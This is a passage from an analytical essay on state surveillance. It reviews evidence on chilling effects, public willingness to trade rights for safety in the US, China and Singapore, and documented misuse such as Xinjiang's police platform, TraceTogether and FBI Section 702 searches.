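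Growth in total traffic is good evidence against the claim that surveillance has silenced the internet, but it does not show that people are equally willing to discuss every subject. Discussion of films and football can grow while discussion of terrorism law shrinks. A 10 percent drop in views of the terrorism articles would be about 290,000 views a month across the English-speaking world, which is tiny beside Wikipedia's total. Traffic growth also cannot show how much more people would have said without surveillance.

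Traffic data can show whether interest in a sensitive topic fell relative to other topics at a known date, but not who stopped reading or why. They also count every page view equally, although one official who decides not to contact a journalist may matter more than thousands of readers who skip an encyclopedia article.

The drop in people reading about dirty bombs probably did little for safety. Plotters are so rare that nearly everyone who stayed away must have been harmless, and a determined plotter could have used a library or another search engine.

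### Experiments on speech

Experiments can establish cause more directly, because the researcher decides who is reminded of surveillance. In January 2015 Elizabeth Stoycheff, a communication researcher at Wayne State University, showed 255 American adults a made-up Facebook post about US airstrikes against Islamic State. Beforehand, 121 of them had seen a notice, repeated three times, that the NSA monitors citizens' online activities. Participants rated how likely they were to like, share or comment on the post, or to write their own on the subject.

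The reminder had no overall effect on willingness to speak. But among the roughly two-thirds of participants who thought surveillance was justified, it made those who believed that most Americans agreed with them more willing to speak and those who felt outnumbered less willing, according to Quartz's *Research finds that government surveillance has a chilling effect on online discourse*. If this is right, surveillance could make debate more one-sided without reducing the amount of speech, and counting posts would not reveal the change.

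The finding is fragile, however. Only about 80 people both saw the reminder and thought surveillance justified, and even fewer felt outnumbered. Dividing a small sample in several ways will sometimes produce a pattern by chance. Participants also reported what they would do rather than what they did. Stoycheff told Quartz that "a lot more work needs to be done" before anyone could draw firm conclusions.

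Later experiments listed by Festic and colleagues had mixed results. In a 2023 experiment by Stoycheff with 540 Americans, a website notice that suggested surveillance produced a chilling effect, but a notice about content moderation did not. In a 2024 experiment, teaching 500 Austrian students about data collection had no significant effect on their behaviour.

Festic and colleagues' own experiment was larger and longer. In September and October 2023 they sent 827 people in German-speaking Switzerland 19 prompts over six weeks. At each prompt, they randomly chose whether a participant saw an account of how companies or governments collect and analyse people's digital traces. Participants were less comfortable searching for information, sharing opinions and disclosing personal details after seeing such accounts than at other times.

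People who saw more of these accounts over the six weeks were not reliably less comfortable than people who saw fewer, so the effect may be a passing reaction that does not build up. But the test of a lasting effect was probably weak, because chance gave most participants similar totals. If each prompt had an even chance of showing an account, more than four in five people would have seen between 7 and 12 accounts. The experiment also measured comfort rather than whether people posted, and an uncomfortable person may post anyway. Because the accounts covered companies as well as states, the experiment cannot isolate the effect of government surveillance.

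Studies also differ on who is most affected. In a 2017 Slate article, *Whose Speech Is Chilled by Surveillance?*, Penney described survey research suggesting that women and younger people may be chilled more than others. In the Swiss experiment, women, older people and less-educated people were less comfortable overall, but the accounts of data collection did not affect any group noticeably more than the rest.

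### Facial recognition at protests

Campaigners and researchers have made strong claims about facial recognition at demonstrations, but there are few measurements of its effect on protesters. Before British police used live facial recognition at protests on 16 May 2026, the campaign group Big Brother Watch predicted in its *Response to the use of live facial recognition at protests* (2026) that it would "put many people off expressing their views", but gave no data. Tech Policy Press' *Surveillance tech heightens chilling effects for disabled protestors*, which opposes such tools, concedes that there may not be extensive evidence of their impact on protesters. *We Asked Americans About Government Surveillance in 2022. Now It's Happening* (Karpa) describes an American experiment on a system that could identify protesters, but the experiment measured support for the system, not whether people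 would stay away from protests.

*When Visibility Becomes a Liability*, a 2026 report from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), gives the most detailed recent account, comparing protests in Turkey, Serbia and Georgia. Protests continued in all three countries, but people hid their identities and gathered in more scattered ways. Younger people made up a disproportionate share of those who kept protesting, while people with more to lose selectively withdrew. A head count could miss this change, because a march can stay the same size while civil servants or parents with insecure jobs stop attending. The comparison cannot separate the effect of surveillance from the effects of arrests or the fear of losing a job.

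Police could test the effect more directly by choosing at random which of a series of similar marches to cover with facial recognition and announcing the choice beforehand. Researchers could then compare attendance and ask marchers about their age and work.

### China, Hong Kong and Singapore

In China, researchers have to rely mostly on survey experiments, in which participants may also censor their answers. *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) used two such experiments with over 2,000 respondents to study how people react when they learn that the state wants surveillance for control. The experiments measured resistance to surveillance, not self-censorship, and someone who opposes monitoring may still keep quiet because of it.

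Another experiment, with more than 500 students at two universities in northern and western China, compared digital surveillance with surveillance by people. Both discouraged political participation, but only surveillance by people damaged the students' trust in others and in the authorities. Students are a narrow group, and their stated intentions are a weak guide to what they would do in a real dispute. Still, the experiment suggests that a government could deter dissent with less resentment by using software instead of informers.

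A survey of the same 504 people in Hong Kong before and after the 2020 national security law found that the law had no direct effect on political expression on Facebook, according to Festic and colleagues. Opponents of the government were more afraid of the law and guarded their privacy more closely, and those who did so were more politically active. People may sometimes protect themselves and keep talking. But the law carries long prison sentences, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of monitoring alone, and the most frightened people may have declined to take part.

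Nobody seems to have published a comparable measurement for Singapore. In 2009 the police put cameras in Speakers' Corner, the park where citizens can demonstrate without a police permit. The government had allowed demonstrations there only since 2008, so the period before the cameras would be too short for a before-and-after comparison. Singapore's strict rules on protest everywhere else would also make it hard to tell whether people were avoiding the cameras or the law.

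### East Germany's informers

In the late 1980s, about 1 percent of East Germans worked for the Stasi as unofficial informers, reporting on colleagues, neighbours and friends. Even so, the Stasi could keep files on only a little more than a third of the population, as Marthews and Tucker (2017) note in *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* when comparing it with digital surveillance.

The economists Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch used differences in the number of Stasi informers per resident to study what happened after German reunification in 1990. As with cameras, a simple comparison could mislead, because the Stasi may have recruited more people where it expected opposition. But each district office had some freedom to decide how intensively to recruit, so neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border could be similar in most respects and still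 have quite different numbers of informers.

In the 2021 study, people from counties with more informers trusted strangers and public institutions less after reunification. They also earned less, were more often unemployed and were less likely to run their own business. These effects lasted for years after the Stasi ceased to exist. An earlier study by Marcus Jacob and Marcel Tyrell also linked a denser Stasi presence to lower voter turnout and less involvement in organisations.

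A link between trust and income is plausible, since people who distrust strangers may avoid business partners, colleagues and contacts who could help them. But besides using informers, the Stasi blocked careers and imprisoned people, and districts with more informers may have punished more people as well. District governments differed in other ways too, and comparing neighbouring counties removes these differences only if they had little effect near the border. The study therefore seems to measure the lasting harm from an intrusive police state more than the harm from observation alone.

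This evidence is more relevant to China than to the United States or Singapore. Minxin Pei estimates that informants make up a similar share of China's population, although many of them may report very little. Street cameras and bulk phone records do not require anyone to inform on a friend, and the experiment with Chinese students suggests that they may damage trust less. Nobody has yet followed a population for decades after a government built a digital surveillance system, so the long-term effects could be larger than these short studies suggest.

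## Surveys of what people are willing to give up

People who search or post less freely because of surveillance may still think it is worth having. Economists and pollsters have asked people whether they would accept a loss of freedom in return for a gain in safety. Most accept some version of the exchange, and more do when they are frightened. Chinese respondents are usually the most willing, although some may be hiding their views.

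### Rights and health in the pandemic

The largest study of this kind is *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023), which draws on about 550,000 survey responses from 15 countries between March 2020 and January 2021. About 1,000 people a week answered a short online survey in each of 13 countries, including the United States and Singapore. A longer survey in spring 2020 covered 13,352 people in seven countries, including the United States and China. The surveys were about Covid-19, so the results apply to crime and terrorism only by analogy.

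Participants rated from 0 to 10 how much they agreed with statements such as "I am willing to sacrifice my own rights and freedoms" in a crisis to protect everyone's health. Alsan and colleagues counted a 6 or more as willing. In the first weeks, more than 80 percent of Chinese respondents were willing, compared with 61 percent of Americans and 42 percent of Japanese. The gap between China and the United States was much wider, at 39 points, on letting the government access personal data.

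Singapore came near the middle of the 15 countries in willingness to give up freedoms. People there who worried more about health were only slightly more willing than others. An increase of one standard deviation in worry (a typical difference between two people) went with a rise of 4.4 percentage points in willingness, the smallest in any country, compared with 15.3 points in the United States. Singapore had very few Covid deaths in 2020, and many residents may have supported the restrictions whatever their own worries.

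Worried people may differ from others in many ways, so Alsan and colleagues measured the effect of worry in two further ways. In the weekly data, they used short-term rises in local Covid deaths as an instrumental variable, adjusting for lockdowns and earlier deaths. In the longer survey, they randomly chose half the participants outside China to read about how fast the virus could spread and see pictures of overwhelmed hospitals. The table gives the effect of one standard deviation more worry, in percentage points:

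| Willing to | Estimate from local deaths | Estimate from the experiment | Gap between China and the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice own rights | 10.5 | 16.0 | 22.4 |
| Relax privacy protections | 12.9 | 20.3 | 39.3 |
| Let the government control the media | 17.4 | 21.1 | 42.2 |
| Suspend democratic procedures | 22.9 | 13.8 | Not asked in China |

Alsan and colleagues also combined related questions into indexes. A one-standard-deviation increase in worry shifted people's scores by 68 percent of the gap between Chinese and American respondents on the index of rights in general, and by 83 percent on the privacy index.

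Those percentages are estimates for a much larger increase in worry than the experiment produced. The information raised worry by only 0.13 standard deviations and moved people by about a tenth of the gap. Scaling this up almost eightfold assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the increase in worry. The margin of error is also wide: for privacy, it runs from about 40 percent of the gap to more than all of it.

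Still, fear made people more willing to give up rights under both methods, which suggests that Chinese and American attitudes are not fixed national traits. Willingness fell between March and June 2020 as worries eased. Surveillance equipment that a government buys during a scare may well outlast the public's support for it.

### Who was less willing

Poorer people were less willing to give up rights. In the longer survey, people in the bottom quarter by income were 14 points less willing than those in the top quarter, and people without a college degree were 7 points less willing than graduates. Black Americans were 8 points less willing than white Americans, although the pandemic hit them harder. Alsan and colleagues write in their summary that this pattern holds in every country, but Spain is an exception for income in their weekly data, and they recorded race only in the United States.

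The pattern remained among people who were equally worried, so differences in worry do not explain it. Alsan and colleagues suggest that Black Americans value rights they had to fight for, and have few other ways to influence government, such as lobbying or political donations. Experience of repression seems to matter elsewhere too. South Koreans who had fled the North, or whose close relatives had, were much less willing to give up rights than other South Koreans.

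Poorer people also had a practical reason to object, since lockdowns cost workers more if they could not work from home. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Black respondents were also about 20 percent less willing than white respondents to relax privacy protections, which would not reduce their wages. They were more reluctant to let the government track infected people, but there was no racial gap over tracking everyone. Perhaps they expected selective tracking to fall mostly on people like them, which would fit Waldron's objection. Or tracking everyone may have seemed so extreme that white respondents objected just as much.

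### The effect of reading about restrictions

Information can also make people less willing to give up rights. In *The Health of Democracies during the Pandemic* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023), the same team ran a companion experiment with 8,206 people in five Western democracies. A randomly chosen group read about how China and South Korea had restricted civil liberties to contain the virus. They became less willing to sacrifice rights and more worried that rights would erode in the long run, but not more supportive of democratic procedures in general.

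Together, the two experiments suggest that how many people accept the exchange depends partly on whether they have just read about the danger or the restrictions. A government that controls the press can influence which one people read about, so high support in a country like China is weaker evidence of informed consent than it would be in a country with a free press.

### Feeling safer near cameras

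Cameras could also make people feel safer, which has some value even if crime does not change. In *The heterogeneous impact of public security cameras on safety perceptions in cities*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared 22,572 camera contracts that Chinese police signed between 2013 and 2017 with a national survey in which 11,411 city residents rated the safety of their community on a four-point scale. Local residents felt safer in cities where police had spent more on cameras per person, but migrants did not.

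The gain in perceived safety for locals was tiny. Liang and colleagues report that 10 percent more spending raised it by 0.2 points, but their estimated effect of 0.020 per unit of the natural logarithm of spending gives only about 0.002 points (0.020 × ln(1.1)). Even ten times the spending would add only about 0.05 points, less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

Migrants did feel safer near cameras if they trusted their neighbours or exchanged help with them. Liang and colleagues attribute the difference between migrants and locals to migrants' weaker position in Chinese cities, where the household registration system can limit their access to public services. Migrants may also expect police to use the cameras to check on them, although the study did not test this. The difference is uncertain, because it was only weakly significant and the sample had about three times as many locals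 as migrants.

Police may put cameras where residents already feel unsafe. To account for this, Liang and colleagues used earlier protests, which lead police to buy cameras, as an instrumental variable. This assumes that protests affect people's sense of safety only through cameras, which is doubtful. Liang and colleagues also found that cameras made people feel safer only in cities where residents trusted the local authorities more.

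A similar study would be harder in Singapore, where people already feel very safe. Safety was the best-rated of 17 characteristics of the country in a survey by Ipsos (2020), at 83 percent.

### Facial recognition and street cameras

Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel (2021), in *Between security and convenience*, surveyed internet users in four countries in August and September 2019. The table covers the 6,099 respondents who had heard of facial recognition:

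| Share of respondents who | China | United States | United Kingdom | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept facial recognition in general | 67% | 48% | 50% | 38% |
| Oppose it in general | 9% | 25% | 22% | 31% |
| Accept government use | 51% | 37% | 42% | 38% |
| Accept central government as the operator | 60% | 35% | 47% | 37% |
| Accept private companies as the operator | 17% | 30% | 20% | 15% |

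Only about half of the Chinese respondents accepted government use, and they were less likely than the Americans to accept private companies as operators. Kostka and colleagues recruited people through phone apps, so their sample probably under-represents older and rural people, who are less often online.

Acceptance depended heavily on whether people thought the technology worked. Americans who believed it improved security had 2.3 times the odds of accepting it, compared with those who did not. A later study of the same four countries found that privacy concerns affected support in all of them and that fear of terrorism mattered more in the United States than in some of the others, according to Biometric Update's *Study finds factors behind a society’s acceptance of biometric surveillance*.

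Opinion on ordinary cameras is easier to compare, because one international survey asked the same question in all three countries. In China, 82 percent of respondents in 2018 thought their government should have the right to keep people under video surveillance in public areas (World Values Survey, 2023). The figure was 66 percent in the United States in 2017 (World Values Survey, 2024) and close to two-thirds in Singapore. These two results are similar even though the countries have very different legal systems. In China, 43 percent said "definitely", against 22 percent in the United States.

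### Singapore's answers in more detail

In Singapore, the Institute of Policy Studies, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, interviewed 2,012 residents face to face between November 2019 and March 2020. Twenty-six percent thought the government should have the right to monitor emails and other online exchanges, according to the World Values Survey. More than three-quarters opposed letting the government collect information about residents without their knowledge, according to The Business Times' *Singaporeans have high level of confidence in government but politically uninterested* (2021). Older people and those with more confidence in state institutions were more accepting of surveillance.

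Support for visible cameras therefore does not extend to everything an agency might do with the footage. Few people see how police combine footage with other records, and the survey did not ask about that.

A few weeks later, during Singapore's partial lockdown, the institute surveyed 1,537 people online. *Singaporeans ready to give up some privacy for safety* (Tay, 2020) reported that just under half accepted phone tracking without consent to trace infections, and about six in ten wanted to make a contact-tracing app compulsory. Among people who found it very difficult to concentrate because of the pandemic, 67 percent accepted the tracking. The difference from the earlier survey fits the finding that fear makes people more willing to give up privacy, but the two surveys used different questions and recruited people differently.

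*Navigating Public Opinion on AI in Singapore* (2025), a study from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, found that worries about privacy and security persisted as the government promoted artificial intelligence.

### Fear and honest answers

Chinese respondents also have the most reason to be careful about what they tell an interviewer. In the World Values Survey, 88.5 percent of them said their country respected human rights, compared with 87.6 percent in Singapore and 56.8 percent in the United States (Ng, 2021, *Most S’poreans aren’t interested in politics*). China's record is unlikely to be so much better than America's. Some respondents may have been afraid to say otherwise, while others may have understood "human rights" differently or known little about abuses.

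Researchers can test for fear with a list experiment. They randomly divide people into two groups and show one group, say, three harmless statements. The other group sees the same three and a sensitive one, such as "I support the government". Each person reports only how many statements they agree with, so the researcher does not learn which ones. If the averages are 1.8 and 2.4, about 60 percent of people agree with the sensitive statement:

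share who agree = average with the sensitive statement − average without it

In a study published in 2024, the political scientists Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick measured support for the Communist Party in China in two ways. Support was above 90 percent when they asked people directly, but between 50 and 70 percent in list experiments, in which people say how many statements on a list they agree with but not which ones. The difference may be due to fear of answering the direct question honestly.

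List experiments have problems of their own. Someone who agrees with every statement gives away their opinion, so a frightened person may still report a lower number. The estimates are also imprecise. With 1,000 people in each group and answers that typically vary by about one statement, the margin of error is roughly nine percentage points either way. People may also undercount when a list is longer, which would make support look lower than it is. Timothy Frye and colleagues found signs of this in Russia.

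If Chinese answers about cameras were inflated as much as answers about the party, true support would be 42 to 62 percent, below the American figure. That estimate is probably too low, because criticising cameras is less dangerous than criticising the party, and 18 percent of Chinese respondents said the government should not have the right to film people in public. But even a modest exaggeration would affect Alsan and colleagues' comparison. If Chinese willingness to sacrifice rights were overstated by 10 points, the gap with the United States would shrink from 22 points to 12, less than the 16-point effect of worry in the experiment.

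Comparisons within China are more reliable if fear inflates everyone's answers equally, but it may not. People in cities with more cameras might be more reluctant to call their community unsafe, which would exaggerate the small gain that Liang and colleagues found.

### Why agreement does not show that surveillance works

Survey questions are often worded as if the benefit were certain. Someone who agrees to give up rights "in order to maintain" public health is assuming that doing so will work, which respondents usually cannot check. Many people who support street cameras, for example, probably hope to prevent violence, but the field studies found that cameras mainly reduce theft.

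In the longer pandemic survey, participants said how many of 100 people who would otherwise die of Covid-19 a policy must save to win their support. The average was 55 for tracking the phones of all citizens and 49 for tracking only people who had tested positive. The answers are rough, since people without a firm view tend to choose the middle of a scale. But they suggest that many people who accept surveillance in principle want a large benefit from it, and that they see only a small difference between mass and targeted tracking.

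People may also agree to terms that later change. Singapore's government had said it would use TraceTogether data only for contact tracing, and the public outcry of 2021 followed "an unexpected U-turn" on that promise (Teo and Harjani, 2021, *Smart Nation*). Residents who had supported a compulsory app in May 2020 had no reason to expect this.

Others may accept surveillance because they see no way to avoid it. In a 2021 Ipsos survey, 91 percent of respondents in Singapore agreed that everyone would inevitably lose some privacy because of new technology, the highest share among the 25 countries surveyed, according to the trade publication Marketing-Interactive. People who think this way may tell a pollster that they accept cameras even if they don't expect to be any safer.

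## Documented misuse, and the limits that held or failed

People who tell a pollster that they accept a surveillance system are accepting the purpose its operators have described. Officials often use the system or its data for other purposes later, which is called function creep. This happens easily because most of the cost of surveillance comes at the start. Once a government has paid for the cameras and the database, a new use may require only a search.

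Surveillance has spread to new uses in all three countries. This function creep can be legal, and an officer can also abuse a system whose purpose has never changed. In 2023 the police chief of Sedgwick, Kansas, searched Flock's license plate readers 228 times to follow a former girlfriend and her new partner. Singapore put a legal limit on one new use within a month of disclosing it, American limits have worked unevenly, and nothing inside China stopped the most serious case.

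### Xinjiang's police platform

The authorities in Xinjiang built the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police system, after a series of attacks. In March 2014 attackers with knives killed 31 people at the railway station in Kunming, in south-west China, and in May a bombing at a market in Ürümqi, Xinjiang's capital, killed 39. The government began a "strike hard" campaign against terrorism. From about 2016 the region's police used the platform to combine data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits and to pick out people for officers to investigate.

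The platform covered far more people than suspected terrorists. Human Rights Watch, an international campaign group, obtained a copy of its phone app and reverse-engineered it with a German security firm. Their 2019 report found that the app directed officers to 36 types of people, including some whose behaviour was lawful, such as those who had stopped using a smartphone or who collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm". It also sent officers to ask why a household was using an unusual amount of electricity, which was lawful too.

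In November 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published leaked Chinese government documents. According to one bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017, roughly one resident in 400. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" centres and put another 706 in criminal detention. Even if 1,000 of the people flagged had been planning attacks, more than 14,000 of those sent to the centres would not have been.

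A leaked list from the region's Aksu prefecture supports this. It named more than 2,000 detainees whom the platform had flagged. According to Human Rights Watch, it gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for only about a tenth of them.

China's embassy in London called the 2019 documents fabricated, and Chinese officials described the centres as vocational schools that protected people from extremism. They also said that Xinjiang had had no terrorist attack since December 2016, which may be true. Residents of Ürümqi had good reason to want the bombings to stop. But locking up a large part of a population would probably prevent attacks even if the software picked people at random, so the lack of attacks is no evidence that the platform could identify attackers. In August 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity.

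No Chinese court or legislature restrained the platform. In December 2019 the regional government said everyone in the centres had "graduated". Foreign researchers and journalists found that some centres had closed, but many detainees had gone to prison instead. The United States restricted exports to Hikvision, Dahua and other suppliers in October 2019, which raised the companies' costs, but there is no sign that the restrictions changed how police in Xinjiang chose people to investigate.

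### TraceTogether in Singapore

Singapore launched TraceTogether in March 2020 to trace people who had been near someone with Covid-19. Phones with the app exchanged Bluetooth signals and stored an encrypted record of each other for 25 days. A user who tested positive uploaded the record, and health officials called the contacts. In June 2020 Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister responsible for the government's digital projects, said the data was "purely for contact tracing".

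On 4 January 2021 a ruling-party member of Parliament asked whether police could use the data. Desmond Tan, a junior home affairs minister, replied that they could, because the Criminal Procedure Code let them demand any data they needed for an investigation. Nearly 80 percent of residents had joined the programme by then. Balakrishnan told Parliament the next day that he had not thought of the code when he made the promise, and that police had already used the power once, in a murder investigation.

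Four days after the disclosure, the government said it would change the law, and Parliament passed the amendment on 2 February. The amendment overrode the Criminal Procedure Code for contact-tracing data, so police could use the data only for seven categories of serious crime, such as murder, terrorism, kidnapping and serious sexual offences. An official who used the data for anything else faced up to two years in prison. When the programme wound down in early 2023, the government said it would keep only the records from the murder case.

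No official had broken the law, because the minister's promise had no legal force. Australia had avoided the problem in May 2020 by making it a crime to use data from its tracing app for anything except contact tracing. Singapore's amendment was weaker because it kept part of the new use and let police decide, without asking a judge, when a case qualified. It was a real limit, but it covered only this dataset, and police can still demand other agencies' data under the code.

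### FBI searches of Section 702 data

In 2025, the FBI received messages collected on about 3 percent of Section 702 targets, according to ODNI. Its staff can search those messages for information about an American if they have specific facts suggesting that the search will find foreign intelligence.

From about 2016, FBI staff ran searches that did not meet this standard. An April 2022 court opinion put the number at over 278,000, according to *FISA Court's Section 702 Opinion and Memo, Explained* (Broukhim and Jovanovic, 2023). The searches covered people involved in the 2020 protests over the police killing of George Floyd, suspects in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and 19,000 donors to a candidate for Congress. The analyst who searched for the donors suspected foreign influence on the campaign, but Justice Department lawyers found that only eight of the search terms had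 enough of a foreign connection to be allowed.

The number of improper decisions was much smaller than 278,000, because the FBI's software can run thousands of searches as one "batch job". If the reason for a batch is bad, every search in it breaks the rules. Batch jobs also make it easy to search for a great many people.

Justice Department lawyers who review FBI searches found the problem. In 2018 the FISA court ruled that the FBI's practices violated both Section 702 and the Fourth Amendment, but the violations continued for years. The FBI blamed a misunderstanding between its staff and the department's lawyers, and said it had already fixed the problems, according to the Anchorage Daily News (2023). The public learned of the 278,000 searches in May 2023, 13 months after the court's April 2022 opinion.

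The number of searches for Americans then fell steeply, on figures from ODNI and The Record, a cybersecurity news site:

| Year to November | FBI searches for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The 2021 figure is unusually high because it includes about 1.9 million search terms from an investigation into foreign hackers, most of them related to possible victims. Much of the later fall came from simple changes. Staff had to opt in to searching Section 702 data, which had been included by default, and a lawyer had to approve batch jobs. The court credited changes like the opt-in rule with cutting searches by about half.

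DOJ OIG's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), by the Justice Department's internal watchdog, covers the first year after Congress tightened the rules in April 2024. It found that the widespread improper searches seemed to have ended and that most remaining violations were slips such as typing errors. Given the FBI's record, it declined to conclude that the problem was over. Several FBI and Justice Department witnesses worried that staff now avoided searches they ought to run and could miss a threat, but the report calls their explanations for the decline in searches anecdotal.

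Only 28 percent of the searches returned anything in 2025, down from 38 percent in 2024, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026). ODNI argues that an empty result can be useful because it may clear someone who shares a name with a terrorist.

The official figures may also be incomplete. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing from a group that wants a warrant requirement, reports that in August 2024 Justice Department lawyers discovered a "filtering" tool that let FBI staff search the data without recording a reason or getting approval. Nobody counted or audited those searches. The department shut the tool down early in 2025, but a court opinion from 17 March 2026 reportedly found that the FBI was using a similar one, and that the NSA and the CIA had them too. If so, the fall in violations covers only the searches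 that auditors could see.

The government has not released the March 2026 opinion. The public knows of it only because *The New York Times* reported it in April (The American Prospect, 2026). The 2024 law gave officials 180 days to review the ruling for release, and that period ended in mid-September. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, sued on 24 November to obtain the opinion. In *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, Laperruque (2026) accuses the administration of breaking the law to hide its own misconduct.

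An earlier limit, in force from 2018 to 2024, required the FBI to get a court order before reading Americans' messages in certain criminal investigations. According to Goitein, the FBI never complied with it. Legal limits have not helped defendants much either. In December 2024, a federal judge in New York ruled that FBI searches on Agron Hasbajrami, who had admitted trying to support terrorists, violated the Fourth Amendment. But the judge refused to throw out the evidence, and Hasbajrami stayed in prison, according to TheBlaze, a conservative news site.

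### Immigrants and protesters

American police usually justify plate readers as a way to find stolen cars and violent criminals. In May 2025, 404 Media obtained logs of more than 4,000 searches that local police had run on Flock's plate-reader network for federal immigration officers or with an apparent immigration purpose. Illinois had already banned the use of its plate data for immigration enforcement. A state audit in August 2025 found that US Customs and Border Protection had been able to search Illinois cameras anyway, and Flock paused its pilot projects with federal agencies.

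Police also used the network against protesters. The Electronic Frontier Foundation reported in November 2025 that more than 50 agencies ran hundreds of searches related to protests. *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance* (Bondank, 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that Flock promised to read license plates but has built a system that can track dissenters.

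Journalists and campaigners could find these searches because officers had typed words such as "immigration" or "protest" as the reason. Typing "investigation" would have left no such trace. Flock's new rule requires officers to enter a case code, which should make vague reasons harder to give, but the code will help only if somebody checks it against a real case.

ICE's face-scanning app, Mobile Fortify, began with photographs that the government held for other purposes, including pictures of travellers entering the country. By June 2025 officers were scanning people in the street with their phones and comparing their faces with about 200 million images. According to an internal document that 404 Media obtained, people could not refuse a scan, and the government would keep the photographs for 15 years, even those of citizens. In one Oregon case officers scanned a woman twice and got two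 different names. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, says the app is lawful. Illinois and Chicago sued in January 2026 to stop its use.

ICE also buys location data that phone apps collected mainly for advertising. In 2023 the department's inspector general found that ICE and two other agencies had broken their own privacy rules when buying it. ICE said it had stopped, but by late 2025 it had bought a tool that can show the phones in a whole neighbourhood. *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State* (Epstein, 2026), a paper by a lawyer at the ACLU of Massachusetts, describes how such data makes it easier for agencies to track people at protests and people who legally watch ICE officers at work.

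Epstein also describes ELITE, a Palantir app that shows ICE officers a map of people they could deport, with a file on each person and a score for how likely the address is to be right. The State Department uses software in a programme called "catch and revoke", which cancels foreigners' visas over their political activity. Epstein writes as a campaigner, and the administration would call much of this ordinary enforcement of immigration law. But the people affected are mostly foreigners, minorities and political opponents, the groups Waldron predicted would be harmed most.

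The main restraints have come from states, cities and courts. In November 2026 a federal appeals court blocked the Justice Department from obtaining a large set of journalists' LinkedIn records in a leak investigation. The judges thought the search would expose many confidential sources unconnected to the case, according to Political Wire's *Appeals Court Hands Trump Setback in Leak Probe* (2026).

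### Arrests after false face matches

American police forces that use facial recognition generally tell the public that a match is only a lead, which detectives must confirm with other evidence, but some have treated it as proof. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched blurry security footage to his old driving licence photo. Police held Williams for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

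Detectives in Detroit thought they had confirmed the match because a security contractor had picked Williams out of a set of six photographs. But the contractor had only watched the same footage. The procedure is weak even with an eyewitness. A witness who guesses among six photographs has a one-in-six chance of picking any given person. A witness is much more likely to pick someone whom software put in the set for looking more like the thief than millions of others do, whether or not that person is guilty. The software match and the photo identification are not independent evidence, because both depend on the same resemblance.

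In April 2025 New York police arrested Trevis Williams on suspicion of exposing himself to a woman. Williams was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described, and phone location data placed him miles away. Surveillance data can therefore also clear an innocent person, but the police didn't check his location data before arresting him.

In January 2025, the *Washington Post* reported that facial recognition had led to at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States, and that 15 police departments had arrested people based on a match alone. Most of the people known to have been wrongly arrested are Black, which is consistent with the higher false match rates found in tests for Black faces.

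Williams sued Detroit, and the city settled in June 2024. It paid $300,000 and agreed that police would no longer arrest anyone or put anyone in a photo lineup based on a face match alone. The rule is sensible because it addresses the detectives' mistake and still lets them use the software to find leads, but it applies only to Detroit. Most states do not require police to tell defendants that software identified them, so someone who pleads guilty to a minor charge may never find out.

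### The oversight board

Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board on the recommendation of the 9/11 Commission, to check that counterterrorism powers did not intrude too far on privacy. Its reports on phone records and Section 702 are still the most detailed public accounts of what the programmes achieved. In January 2025 the Trump administration told the three Democratic members to resign and then fired them, which left the board with one member.

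Two of the three, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued in February 2025. On 21 May Judge Reggie Walton ruled that the removals were unlawful. Newsday quotes him as writing that a board whose members the president could fire at will would be "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee". The White House replied that the Constitution lets the president remove people who exercise executive power.

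The D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended Walton's ruling during the appeal. The full court declined in July to reconsider the suspension, according to MLex's *US appeals court denies en banc rehearing of stay on PCLOB firings* (2025). The dispute was still unresolved on 13 November 2026, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the judges to side with the board and warned that the case could affect other agencies.

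The board could not investigate individual complaints or order an agency to stop anything. It was useful because it read secret files and published what it could, which nobody else outside the agencies does regularly. The FBI's internal audit office also lost standing in the same period. According to the inspector general, the office had over a dozen vacancies, and in March 2025 its staff learned that it would become part of another division and lose its senior post. Without these bodies, outsiders will find it harder to tell whether FBI staff follow the bureau's rules, even if the rules are good.

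### Courts, local bans and Congress

Some limits have worked. Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records in June 2015, weeks after an appeals court ruled against it. The FISA court, which approves most requests, refused an FBI application in January 2025 because the government had not shown that a foreign power was using the places it wanted to monitor. According to ODNI, in February the court also refused the first request to use Section 702 against drug trafficking, but it approved the expansion in April after the government changed its request.

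Massachusetts' highest court ruled in *Commonwealth v. Augustine* (2014) that police need a warrant to obtain weeks of someone's phone location records, four years before the Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion in *Carpenter*. Neither ruling has stopped agencies from buying similar data from brokers.

San Francisco banned police use of facial recognition in 2019, and more than a dozen American cities and towns followed. The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had evaded the ban at least five times by asking neighbouring forces to run searches, and that officers in Austin, Texas, had done the same at least 13 times. These numbers are small, so the bans probably reduced use of the software greatly.

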